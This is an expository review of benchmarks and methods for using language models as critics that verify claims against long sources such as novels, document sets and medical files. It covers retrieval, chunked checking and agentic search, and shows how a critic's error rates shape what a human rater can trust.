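Of the claims that Opus flagged, 57% were real errors, and it missed 28 other errors. It accepted 95% of the true claims and caught 59% of the false ones, compared with 82% and 65% on NoCha. The true claims in ordinary summaries were easier to confirm than NoCha's, but the errors were no easier to catch.

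At these rates, checking the forty-claim summary of the novel about Ines would produce about two false alarms, compared with seven at the NoCha rates. It would still catch only one of the two errors. A rater could review so few flagged claims, but couldn't assume the rest were correct.

Checking claims in practice is harder than this test in one respect, because Kim and colleagues left out partly supported claims, which are more subjective to judge. Those claims outnumbered the plainly unfaithful ones in the summaries of all five models, so the test covers less than half of the claims that readers found fault with.

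GPT-4 Turbo scored much lower on unfaithful claims when it received only the quotations that readers had picked out (an F1 of 25.9%) than when it received the whole book. The quotations were often too short to make sense alone. One reader said that for some claims, such as those about an author's intent, an accurate citation would be the entire book. A rater who gets a critic's verdict with one quoted line may also have too little context to check it.

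Both checkers scored zero on the errors in Claude 3 Opus's summaries, but there were probably only three or four such errors across the seven books, too few to support a conclusion. As summarisers improve, later critics will have fewer errors to find, and false alarms will make up a larger share of what they flag.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. No one seems to have published a rerun with newer models, so the most direct evidence on real errors in book summaries is more than two years old.

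### Does an invented past fit the novel?

The task in *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is to judge whether a character's invented backstory is consistent with the novel. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote 795 short backstories for 40 characters in 13 English and Chinese novels. Four people who had read the books several times labelled 434 backstories consistent and 361 contradictory.

The labels don't exactly match the verdicts a source-checking critic should give. Two of the backstories concern Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*. In one he secretly studies an Indian medical text in Goa, and in the other he deciphers an alchemist's manuscript as a boy. The annotators rejected the first because Faria never shows any medical expertise, and accepted the second because it suits a learned man. A critic should report both as unsupported, because the novel contains neither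 event.

Yu and colleagues say that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. They appear to count every item except the 94 contradictions that a single detail settles. That would include every backstory consistent with the novel, since a reader can accept one only by knowing that nothing in the novel conflicts with it. Among the contradictions alone, 74% need more than one detail.

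Three other people who knew the books labelled 82% of a 100-item sample correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 68.7%. The people gave both the right label and a valid reason in 79% of cases. Gemini's best run did so in 43%, which means that more than a third of its correct verdicts relied on faulty reasoning.

Gemini got that score from memory, without any text from the novels, so the result isn't evidence that models read novels badly. Other runs supplied up to 20,000 tokens of excerpts, which lowered Gemini's accuracy to 63.3% and made it reject more backstories that fit. None of the experiments gave a model the whole book, so the 13-point gap is between people who had read the novels and a model relying on memory. The gap in reasoning is more relevant to a critic, because a rater has to act on the reason as well as the verdict.

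### Finding a scholar's missing quotation

*Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) tested models on whole books. The researchers removed a quotation from each of 292 passages of published literary scholarship about seven classic novels. The model had to read the novel, about 86,000 tokens on average, and supply the missing quotation. Guessing would almost never work because a novel contains thousands of sentences. A standard search system found 4.5% of the quotations.

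One of the two researchers, who has a degree in English literature and has read all seven novels, attempted 40 of the items as a human baseline, with a searchable copy of each book and its Wikipedia summary. The researcher took about 12 minutes per item, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 45 seconds. The researcher found 22 of the 40 quotations (55.0%). Gemini found 25 (62.5%) when it had to explain its choice and 23 when it did not.

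By mid-2025, a model with a whole book in its input had passed one human baseline on one task. Gemini led a single reader by only three items, and its answers were longer, which gave them more chances to include the right sentence. But the result on the 40 items wasn't a fluke, since Gemini scored 64.7% on the full set of 292.

Some answers counted as failures were reasonable. For a passage about the trial in *Frankenstein*, both the reader and Gemini chose the public's reaction to a witness, which fits the argument well, but the scholar had quoted something else. But in a case from *The Scarlet Letter*, where the scholar calls a character melodramatic, the reader correctly picked the moment when horror twists across his face, while the three best models picked a calmer description of his features and uneven shoulders.

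The task resembles finding the scenes that show Ines has stopped trusting her brother, where the evidence may share few words with the claim. But every item has a quotation to find, so the test can't measure how often a model would produce evidence for a false claim.

### Questions about sets of documents

A rater may have to check a report against a set of documents instead of a novel. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests language models, built AA-LCR to test models on such sets. Its 100 questions cover 30 sets of company reports, legal documents, government consultations and similar material, averaging about 99,000 tokens a set. A typical question requires comparing financial figures across several reports. Students wrote the questions and made them hard enough that three weaker models failed to answer them correctly.

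Human testers usually got 40% to 60% right on their first attempt, though they largely agreed with the correct answers once they saw them. OpenAI's o3 led in August 2025 with 69%. Kimi K3 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* in November 2026 with 88.7%.

Some of that rise may not be progress, because the test has a new version and a new grader. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point. That index combines several tests, so a larger change in one of them might not show. Still, the change of grader is unlikely to account for most of a 20-point rise.

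*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. Nearly 100 highly educated people wrote the questions, on sources from 8,000 to 2 million words long. Experts with a search tool and 15 minutes per question scored 53.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the top score on the leaderboard, 63.3%, but the list contains nothing newer than July 2025.

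The easy questions are those that people answered correctly within ten minutes, so people score 100% on them by definition. On the others, people scored 25.1%, the same as guessing. Gemini scored 75.0% on the easy questions and 56.1% on the others, so its whole advantage over people came from questions that they couldn't answer in the time allowed. It failed a quarter of the questions that a person could settle in ten minutes, so a rater with half an hour could catch some of such a model's mistakes by checking a few verdicts personally.

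Medical records show another split, between saying nothing false and saying everything needed. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes a test built on ten invented patient files of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens. Three models vote on whether an answer is free of false statements and whether it includes all the key facts. The best results on the hard questions in Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, as of November 2026, were:

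| Measure | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No false statements | GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9% |
| All key facts included | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.8% |
| Both | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43.9% |

The best current models can answer questions about a patient's file with almost no contradictions of the file, but they often omit something the question asked for. A critic that made the same kinds of mistakes would raise few false alarms but miss many errors. The comparison is loose because these models were answering questions, not checking claims.

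Wisedocs also included questions with one part that the file doesn't answer, where the only correct response is that the matter is not documented. This is the problem of Ines and Rome in a medical setting. *LongHealth* (2025), an earlier test on long clinical documents, concluded that models were not accurate enough for reliable clinical use, especially when they had to notice that information was missing. Artificial Analysis gives no separate score for such questions, so its results don't show how far the newest models have overcome this problem.

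### Verdicts on filings and legal work

*FinDVer* (2024) is one of the few tests on long professional documents that ask for a verdict on a claim, which is what a critic has to produce. A model reads a financial document, including its tables, and must label a claim "entailed" or "refuted" and explain why. In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) use 700 of these claims, half of them true, so guessing gives 50%. The documents average between 40,000 and 55,000 tokens, less than half the length of the novel about Ines. Elaraby and Maheswari describe the leading models of 2024 as far behind human experts on *FinDVer*.

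FinDVer has only two labels, so it has none for a claim that a filing neither confirms nor contradicts. A critic also needs a verdict for such claims, because a summary might say that a company plans to close a factory when the filing doesn't mention closures.

In legal work, testers already rely on checks against sources. Artificial Analysis runs a test by the company Harvey that has 120 private tasks. Work that contains a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The scores measure how well models write legal documents, not how many fabrications the checkers miss.

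### When a model writes the test

Because human readers are expensive, several newer tests use claims that a model wrote. SynClaimEval mainly studies whether such claims make good training material. GPT-4o condensed government reports, medical papers, meeting transcripts and stories to at most 1,000 words each, wrote true claims from the summaries, and then altered them to make false ones. Training on these claims improved verdicts modestly and unevenly, and explanations more consistently. The test documents average under 7,000 tokens, which is short for a test of checking claims against long sources.

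*LC-Eval* (Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues, 2025) uses whole books. GPT-4o summarised each book in 4,000-token pieces, using its earlier summaries as context, and then wrote a paragraph of up to five true and false claims. The 400 English paragraphs are about books averaging about 58,000 words, and 84 of the sources exceed 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o itself did poorly on some of LC-Eval's tasks, which also include question answering.

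Claims based on a summary can be too easy, because they cover only what the summary kept. One example in SynClaimEval is the claim that personnel costs make up about 90% of US senators' office spending. This is a central finding of the source report, and the model's summary already contained it almost word for word. Pham and colleagues' claims from outlines were probably so much easier than NoCha's for the same reason.

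The labels can also be wrong. If the summary contains an error, a claim that repeats it is labeled "true". This is a real danger with books, since Kim and colleagues found that 22% of the claims in GPT-4's summaries were not fully faithful. A true claim can also be labeled "false" if a detail that the model invents happens to be in a part of the source that the summary left out.

Both studies had people check the claims. In SynClaimEval, annotators agreed with 97% to 99% of the labels in a sample of 540, all from documents cut to about 4,000 tokens. For LC-Eval, three annotators compared each item with the book, and the researchers kept the item if at least two accepted it. Such checks are weaker for books than for short documents, because an annotator who searches a book without reading all of it can't rule out that it supports a claim.

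Even a few wrong labels matter once critics are accurate. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and a critic independently misjudges 2% of the claims. The critic will disagree with the answer key on about 4% of the claims, and the key will be wrong in half of those cases. The test then can't distinguish this critic from a slightly better one.

The mix of true and false claims in a test can also make a model look better at finding errors. In SynClaimEval's test set, 80% of the claims are false, so a model could score 80% by rejecting everything. In FABLES, readers rejected about 8% of the claims, and 57% of the claims that Claude 3 Opus flagged were real errors. If it had caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates on SynClaimEval's mix of claims, that share would have been 98%.

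It is better to have models write the claims and people who know the source label them, as Yu and colleagues did. They also checked whether models judge their own writing differently and found no consistent pattern. GPT-4o scored slightly lower on its own backstories than on DeepSeek-R1's, while DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on its own. *LongBench Pro* (2026) similarly has models draft difficult questions and experts correct them. It tested 46 models and found that the length they can use is still typically shorter than their developers claim.

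### The task and the year

The table lists the tests with a model score. "People" means people working under the test's conditions, which usually included a time limit or a search tool.

| Test | Source length | Who wrote the items | Chance | People | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLES | Under 125K tokens | Models, while summarising | 17% (F1) | None; readers set the labels | 58.2% (F1), Claude 3 Opus, 2024 |
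| PRELUDE | Novels, but the model saw no text | Models; readers set the labels | About 50% | 82% | 68.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 |
| Missing quotations | 86K tokens | Literary scholars | Near 0% | 55.0% (one reader) | 62.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 |
| LongBench v2 | 8K to 2M words | Educated professionals | 25% | 53.7% | 63.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | About 100K tokens | Students | Near 0% | 40–60% | 88.7%, Kimi K3, 2026 |
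| MLCR-AA | 25K to 64K tokens | Wisedocs | Near 0% | None | 43.9%, Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 |

Improvement over time is clearest where different generations of models were given the same test. With the same prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 38.5% of the missing quotations and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 64.7%. GPT-4o, the most accurate model on NoCha in 2024, found at most 27.4%. Scores on AA-LCR have also risen since 2025, though there is uncertainty about its grader. Scores from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model finds and combines evidence.

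The same model performs differently on different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 62% and 69% on three of these tests, but its results vary more after adjusting for guessing. On a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, it scored 37% on PRELUDE, 51% on LongBench v2 and 62.5% on the missing quotations. Claude 3 Opus raised far fewer false alarms on ordinary summaries than on NoCha in the same year.

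The two results from 2026 differ by 45 points. Neither the year nor the length can explain the gap, because the models are of the same generation and the medical files are shorter than AA-LCR's document sets. The medical questions demand more judgement, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every key fact and nothing false. A critic's list of errors has to meet much the same standard before a rater can rely on it without opening the source.

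## Ways to avoid one long read

A critic can avoid reading a whole novel at once by searching for the relevant passages, reading the book in pieces, keeping notes as it goes, or writing a program that does some of this work. Each method shortens the text the model handles at any one time, but the system has to choose the right passages and then combine the findings.

### Retrieve, then judge

With retrieval, a program cuts the book into excerpts, ranks them by how well they match the claim and gives the model only the best matches. Karpinska and colleagues tried this on NoCha with BM25, a standard formula that scores an excerpt by the words it shares with the claim, giving rare words more weight. The excerpts averaged 285 words. GPT-4o received the top 5, 25 or 50 in order of rank, so a scene from the end of the book could come before one from the beginning.

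| What GPT-4o read | True claims right | False claims right | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 33.7% | 90.0% | 28.2% |
| 25 excerpts | 57.5% | 81.7% | 44.1% |
| 50 excerpts | 65.7% | 79.6% | 49.7% |
| Whole book | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |

The last row covers only the 617 pairs whose books fit in GPT-4o's window. The gap was similar on a shared set of about 350 pairs, where GPT-4o's accuracy was 51.0% with 50 excerpts and 58.2% with the whole book. GPT-4o kept most of its accuracy when it read only the 50 excerpts, which made up 17% of a book on average.

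Retrieval worked best for claims that could be checked against a single sentence. With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 73.3% of the sentence-level pairs right, 45.8% of the passage-level pairs and 41.4% of the global ones. Going from 25 excerpts to 50 raised the global score by 12 points but the passage score by only two. This suggests that global claims need more and more of the book to be retrieved, until the model is reading all of it again. The samples are small, though, so the difference between 41.4% and the 48% that GPT-4o got on its global pairs with the whole book could be chance.

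The first two columns matter more to a rater. With fewer excerpts, GPT-4o rejected more true claims, apparently because it treated a lack of support in the excerpts as evidence that the claim was false. Min and colleagues found the same mistake in small models given partial evidence. For the forty-claim summary of the novel about Ines, these rates would mean about 25 false alarms with five excerpts, 13 with fifty and nine with the whole book.

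BM25 also can't connect Rome with the Spanish Steps. Newer search programs compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. Li and colleagues give the search a summary of the whole book along with the claim, and they also give the summary to the model that judges the claim. On NoCha's public sample, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 41.3% with ten ordinary excerpts, 31.7% with the summary alone and 52.4% with the summary used in both the search and the judgment. The scores imply that this sample of classics has only 63 pairs.

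### Searching more than once

Simple retrieval searches for evidence only once. In agentic retrieval, the model reads the results of its first search, writes a new query and repeats this until it is ready to answer. To check whether the mill stays in Ines's family, it might search for the sale of the mill, learn the name Alves and then search for Alves's wedding.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and agentic retrieval with full-text reading on 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens, about twice the length of the novel about Ines. The researchers removed every question that any of four leading models could answer from memory. Simple retrieval supplied three 512-token chunks, while agentic retrieval allowed up to eight searches, each returning three chunks.

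| Model | Simple retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Average of 14 model set-ups | 51.5% | 58.0% | 62.4% |

The four named models could fit every book in their context windows. The average also includes models with smaller windows, each tested only on the books that fit, so it is little help in judging which model is best. Within each set-up, all three methods were tested on the same questions, and full text beat agentic retrieval in eight of the 14 set-ups. Some of the exceptions used OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had trouble with formatting as well as reading, failing to put 26% to 31% of their full-text answers in the required format.

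Search was the main limit on simple retrieval. On two-thirds of the questions, the models were either all right or all wrong, as one would expect if the result depended on the excerpts retrieved. Of the questions every model got wrong, 72.6% were answered correctly by at least one model using agentic retrieval. Every model's accuracy still fell as the number of searches rose, probably because harder questions need more searches and extra excerpts can mislead.

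A model that searches repeatedly also has to know when it hasn't found enough. Du, Hu and colleagues show this with a simplified calculation. Suppose that after each search the model gives a right answer with probability a, gives a wrong answer with probability e, and otherwise searches again. If the searches are independent and unlimited, its accuracy is:

a + (1 − a − e)a + (1 − a − e)²a + … = a / (a + e)

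With a = 0.3 and e = 0.1, accuracy is 30% after one search and 75% in the long run. Raising e to 0.3 leaves accuracy after one search at 30% but lowers the long-run figure to 50%. A critic that marks a claim as unsupported after one failed search would similarly lose much of the benefit of searching.

All of these questions have an answer in the book, so SagaScale can't show how well repeated search handles an event that never happens.

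### Checking every chunk

To avoid overlooking a passage, a critic could check the claim against each part of the book separately. For example, it could cut a novel into 100 chunks of 1,300 tokens and report an error if any chunk seems to contradict the claim. That rule makes sense for a wrong date, which a single line can refute, but small error rates on individual chunks add up over the whole book.

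Suppose the critic wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of chunks, independently of one another. A true claim goes unflagged only if the critic makes no such error on any of the 100 chunks, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The critic therefore flags 63% of true claims, or about 24 of the 38 in the summary. To flag only 5%, it would have to make this error in only about one chunk in 2,000.

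Real mistakes would not be independent. A vaguely worded claim might draw false flags from several chunks and a clear one from none, so the critic would wrongly flag fewer than 63% of true claims. Requiring two flags instead of one lowers the 63% to 26%, but the critic would then miss any error that only one passage refutes, such as a wrong month for the fire. Rechecking each flagged passage along with the text around it is probably better. If the recheck removed nine in ten false flags, the critic would wrongly flag about 10% of true claims.

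However, rechecking a single passage can't recover a fact that is split across two chunks. Ines's cousin marries Alves in a chunk that doesn't mention the mill, and Alves buys the mill in another that doesn't mention he is family. Neither chunk alone settles the claim, and the sale may even look like a contradiction. Counting the 100 verdicts differently won't help, because none of them takes both facts into account. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, give this as a reason to avoid chunked checks in commercial systems, and add that verdicts from different chunks can conflict, with no clear way to resolve the disagreement.

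The critic could instead carry notes from one chunk to the next. In a method called Chain-of-Agents, models read the chunks in turn and update a running summary, and a final model answers from that summary. Zhu and colleagues tried it with a 4-billion-parameter model on 310 questions and claims from four benchmarks. The method scored 42.9%, slightly below the 44.5% the same model scored by reading as much of each text as would fit. A model taking notes on chapter three must decide whether to record a detail, such as a cousin's wedding, before it knows whether later events will make that detail matter.

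### Collecting clues and reading them in order

ClueWeaver, the system that Zhu and colleagues built in 2026, also reads the text in pieces, but it passes on the relevant text instead of a verdict on each piece. It works in four steps:

1. It numbers the paragraphs, scores their relevance to the claim and forms short segments around the best ones. Ordinary windows cover the remaining text.
2. One model, the Finder, reads each segment, decides whether it contains a concrete clue and names the paragraphs.
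3. A program puts the chosen passages back into story order and cuts them to a limit. For NoCha, the limit was ten segments and 16,000 characters, or roughly 4,000 tokens.
4. A second model, the Interpreter, judges the claim from these passages, cites paragraph numbers and then rechecks its own verdict against the same passages.

The wedding and the sale can now reach the Interpreter together. But the Finder still has to identify a cousin's marriage as possibly relevant from only the claim and the wedding chapter. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the Finder with much larger rewards for keeping a segment with real evidence than for any other response to it. On questions about detective novels, ClueWeaver scored 55.8%, compared with 49.0% with an untrained Finder and 50.0% when the Interpreter received all the retrieved passages without a Finder.

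On 111 single claims from NoCha, ClueWeaver got 61.3% right, against 49.5% for the same model reading only the start of each book. Much of the gain must therefore come from having access to the rest of the book. The best of the other agent methods, which alternates between searching and reasoning, scored 60.4%, or one fewer claim right. ClueWeaver's lead was clearer over all four benchmarks, at 59.0% against 52.6%.

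The remaining failures often involved clues that were far apart or shared few words with the question. Claims about the whole work are also hard to check, because the 4,000 tokens of selected passages are only about 3% of the novel about Ines, and her slow loss of trust in her brother would have to show in a handful of scenes. The system is also poorly suited to checking the claim that she visits Rome, because the Interpreter can output only "true" or "false". Its training penalised phrases such as "insufficient evidence", which is sometimes the right response to a selection of passages.

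### Searching the text with code

A model that can write programs can read the source in a different way for each claim. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the whole input outside the model's context window, as a variable in a programming environment. At first the model receives only basic facts, such as the length of the text and its opening words. It then writes a short program, receives a shortened version of the output, and writes the next program. A program can search for a word, extract a chapter, or call a language model on each of a hundred pieces. The process ends when the model stores a final answer.

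To check whether Ines visits Rome, such a critic could search for the city's name, have a second model look for signs of Rome in every chunk, and then reread any chunk that model flags. The loop covers every chunk, whereas a search that returns the 50 best matches leaves most of the book unread. The method therefore suits claims that something never happens, provided that the second model recognises indirect signs of Rome, such as a mention of the Spanish Steps.

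Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the approach with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls inside programs. In the first task, from OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. The second is a harder version in which it must consider nearly every pair of entries. In the third, it answers questions that require facts from several of 1,000 documents. The table gives scores, with the average cost per question in brackets.

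| Method | Entries (131K tokens) | Pairs of entries (32K) | 1,000 documents (6M to 11M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 44.0% ($0.14) | 0.1% ($0.16) | Too long |
| Agent with BM25 search | 38.0% ($0.61) | 24.7% ($0.75) | 51.0% ($0.71) |
| Code without model calls | 36.0% ($0.37) | 43.9% ($0.69) | 88.0% ($0.44) |
| Code with one level of calls | 56.0% ($0.43) | 58.0% ($0.33) | 91.3% ($0.99) |
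| Code with up to three levels | 58.0% ($0.51) | 76.0% ($0.39) | 92.0% ($0.51) |

On the document collection, nearly all the gain came from keeping the text outside the window and searching it with code. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file did even better, at 94.0%. On the list of entries, code alone did worse than direct reading, and the improvement came from calls to a second model, which can read each entry for its meaning as a keyword search can't. With only 50 questions about entries, the rise from 44% to 56% amounts to six questions. Costs were also unpredictable. With one level of calls, the standard deviation on this task was $0.85, twice the average cost.

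In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two open models and got less encouraging results. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on the entries task by reading directly, 60.0% with one level of calls and 55.0% with two. On a plain needle test, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 100% without code, 85% with one level and 70% with two, while the average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one run, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" planted in the text but answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training.

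DeepSeek's score on the entries task rose from zero to 42.1% with one level of calls, but Wang found that in the zero-score run it had reached the right answers and presented them in the wrong format, so the rise is poor evidence of better reading. Wang used 20 questions per condition and inputs of at most about 65,000 tokens, half the length in the original experiment. Even so, Kimi K2's loss of 27 points suggests that splitting up a text can lower a model's score when it can already read that text well.

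Some of these failures came from the programs and repeated calls. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) describes a successor that replaces the model-written program with fixed, pre-verified routines for splitting the text and combining the results. The model works only on pieces that fit in its context window. This prevents runaway programs, but a fixed split can still put the wedding and the mill in different pieces.

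### Reading with a small window and notes

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about books while keeping at most 20,000 tokens in its context window. The model searches by meaning or by exact words, opens selected lines, and writes notes on its findings, its mistakes and what to try next. When the window fills up, the program keeps the question, the notes and anything after the latest note, and deletes the rest. If the model's confidence in its answer is low, it returns to an earlier note and tries again.

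On 4,708 questions about books, training raised the small model's accuracy from 36.9% to 67.8%. GLM-5.3, which is about 100 times larger, scored 69.3% with the same tools and 74.3% with the whole book in its context window. The small model used an average of 23,000 tokens per question, compared with 167,000 for GLM-5.3 with the whole book. The researchers estimate that this costs about one cent per question for the small model and 27 cents for GLM-5.3.

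Whether search works better than full text depends on the kind of question. On NovelHopQA, whose questions link several facts, GLM-5.3 fell from 75.8% with the whole book to 43.4% with the tools, while the trained small model reached 72.8%. Unfamiliarity with the tools may explain part of GLM-5.3's drop. GPT-5.5 scored 13.1% with the tools, largely because it gave only 21.4% of its answers in the required format.

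The system was less good at detecting its own errors. By the end of training, the model marked only 30% to 40% of its wrong answers as low-confidence, and retries used 43% of the tokens but raised accuracy by one point. A critic with this weakness would give the rater many wrong verdicts without marking them as low-confidence.

The questions all have short answers, and Zhang, Hwang and colleagues did not test true and false claims. At 23,000 tokens per question, the model would see less than a fifth of the novel about Ines. That may be enough to find the line that dates the fire, but not to rule out a week in Rome unless the searches cover every way the novel might describe one.

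### Reciting and quoting the evidence

A critic can also keep the long read but use it only to collect evidence. In the method that Du, Tian and colleagues tested, the model first copies out everything in the source that bears on the question. It then answers in a fresh context containing only the copied text and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained less. On the harder of two question-answering tasks from RULER, it improved from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000.

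The mathematics problems suited the method because all the evidence was in one block at the start of the text. Du, Tian and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate retrieval, and report that small open models did worse with it on RULER because they failed to find the evidence. If a critic doesn't copy out the late scene in which Ines forgives her brother, it will judge the claim about her lost trust without that scene.

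If the critic quotes its evidence word for word, ordinary software can search the source for each quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation, without using another model. This would have helped with one example in NoCha. GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim that a woman named Grace calls a man named Levi to help her get rid of a body. The claim was false because she calls his brother, Tyson. But part of GPT-4o's evidence was a line in which Tyson grabs her by the neck, and Karpinska and colleagues report that no such line exists in the book.

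Another correct verdict would have passed the check even though its evidence didn't support it. GPT-4o rejected the claim that a crime novel gives no hints about how its first victim dies until chapter 11, and quoted a mention of a bloodied handprint from the prologue. The quote is in the book, but the narrator, a mystery writer, is describing what prologues to mysteries usually contain. The victim dies of poison, and the real hint is a remark about a drink.

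A genuine quotation proves only that the words occur in the source. The speaker may be lying, or a later chapter may overturn what the line seems to establish. ClueWeaver's results show that valid citations can accompany many wrong verdicts. On NoCha, 219 of the 222 paragraph numbers that its Interpreter cited belonged to passages it had received, yet it misjudged 43 of the 111 claims. When a critic decides that Ines never goes to Rome, there is usually no line to quote.

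### Training a model to verify

Better search helps little if the model misjudges the excerpts. Li and colleagues tested this by changing one part of their system at a time. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, given the book summary and ten ordinary excerpts, scored 27.0% on NoCha's public sample. Their improved search raised the score to 38.1%. In a separate test, they kept the ordinary search but trained the model on questions about stories and on the claims that Pham and colleagues generated from novels, which raised the score from 27.0% to 50.8%. For this small model, training to judge claims helped more than better excerpts, though the sample is the same 63 pairs.

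In March 2026, Liu, He and colleagues trained a different kind of critic, a detector that generates no text. It reads a document, a question and an answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. It accepts 32,000 tokens, while similar detectors typically accept about 8,000. To teach it to use distant text, the researchers took words that appeared in both halves of a long document and hid them in the second half, so that the model had to look back to restore them.

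The test used 337 answers about documents that averaged 17,500 tokens, and a language model had inserted errors into half of the answers. The new detector caught 55% of the unsupported material. An 8,000-token detector, which had to cut off part of the document in 95% of cases, caught 6%. This gap mainly shows that a checker can't use text it hasn't received. The new detector's F1 was 0.50, which with 55% recall implies a precision of about 46%, so more than half of what it flagged was supported by the document. But it processed 24,000 tokens in 63 milliseconds, so it is a plausible first filter.

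In a separate test of using distant evidence, the underlying model was reliable up to about 2,000 tokens and struggled at 4,000 or more. It could therefore fail to connect the wedding with the sale of the mill even if both were in its input. The novel is also four times as long as the model's input limit.

The mix of training examples also affected false alarms. Liu, He and colleagues found that the detector flagged too much when they added collections in which 89% to 100% of the answers contained errors, compared with 43% in the collection closest to its intended use. Kim and colleagues found that readers rejected about 8% of claims in good book summaries, so a detector for such summaries might need a training mix with an even smaller share of errors.

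### Where the bottleneck moves, and the cost in tokens

Whether these methods save tokens depends on how many claims a critic checks at a time. The table roughly estimates how much text a model would have to read to check forty claims about the 130,000-token novel, assuming about 23 tokens per claim, as in NoCha.

| Method | Tokens for forty claims |
|---|---|
| Whole book once, with all the claims | 0.13 million |
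| 100 chunks, with all the claims alongside each | 0.22 million |
| Up to eight searches per claim, as in SagaScale | Up to 0.5 million in excerpts |
| 50 excerpts per claim, as in NoCha | 0.8 million |
| Notes and searches, at MEMENTO's average | 0.9 million |
| Whole book again for every claim | 5.2 million |

MEMENTO would use far fewer tokens than the method in the last row, but seven times as many as one reading for all forty claims, although a small model's tokens are much cheaper. One reading uses the fewest tokens but is hardest for the model, which has to keep forty claims distinct while it reads. Also judging a contrary version of each claim would double the totals for the methods that take claims one at a time.

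The evidence suggests that these methods mostly change what limits accuracy. With retrieval, the limit is search, and with checking by chunks, it is combining the results. Calling a model on every piece comes closest to solving both problems for tasks like counting entries, where each piece has a clear answer and the program can add up the answers. No one has an equally simple rule for combining scenes to check a claim such as that Ines begins to doubt her brother.

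In the four comparisons on novels (NoCha, ClueWeaver, SagaScale and MEMENTO), the most accurate system was always a model that received the whole book or as much as its window allowed. Smaller models improved a great deal when given help with searching, and search is the only option for sources longer than any window. For a novel that fits, a strong model should probably read the whole text first and then use search to check each error it proposes. This would add little work because the model would search only for evidence about those proposed errors. It could remove false alarms, but it would not find errors that the first reading missed.

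## What an unreliable critic does to a human rater

On NoCha in 2024, GPT-4o labelled 77.5% of true claims and 75.9% of false ones correctly. Suppose a rater uses an equally accurate critic to check a report of 100 claims, 10 of them false. The critic would catch about 8 of the false claims and miss about 2. It would also wrongly reject about 20 of the 90 true claims. The rater would get a list of about 28 alleged errors, and only 27% of them would be real.

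### Why most flags can be wrong

Let f be the share of claims that are false, c the share of false claims that the critic catches, and a the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. Then:

share of flags that are right = cf / (cf + a(1 − f))

For GPT-4o, this is 0.0759 / (0.0759 + 0.2025), or 27%. A critic that labelled 95% of both kinds of claim correctly would catch 9.5 errors on average and raise 4.5 false alarms, so 68% of its flags would be right. The result depends heavily on how many claims are false to begin with:

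| False claims in the report | Flags right at GPT-4o's rates | Flags right at 95% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 28% |
| 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 10% | 27% | 68% |
| 30% | 59% | 89% |
| 50% | 77% | 95% |

The bottom row uses NoCha's mix of claims. The top row is closer to the mix in a good summary, since readers in Kim and colleagues' study rejected about 2% of Claude 3 Opus's claims about novels.

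False alarms reduce the share of flags that are right more than misses do. If GPT-4o had caught every false claim but kept its rate of false alarms, 33% of its flags would have been right. If it had instead halved its false alarms without catching any more false claims, 43% would have been right.

A rater who believed every flag from the GPT-4o critic would misjudge about 23 of the 100 claims, while one who ignored the critic and accepted the whole report would misjudge 10. With the 95% critic, a rater who believed every flag would misjudge 5. Believing every flag beats accepting the whole report only when more than half of the flags are right. This comparison treats accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one as equally bad. If the report gives drug doses, a rater may be willing to check 20 false alarms to find 8 errors.

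The claims the critic doesn't flag are more dependable. About 72 would remain, and about 2 of them would be false, so their error rate would be about 3% instead of 10%.

Counting flags could also help a rater compare two reports. At GPT-4o's rates, a report with no errors would get 22.5 flags on average and the one with ten errors 27.8. If the critic's mistakes were independent, the flawed report would get more flags about four times in five. The comparison is probably less reliable in practice, because a critic may object repeatedly to the same true but surprising fact.

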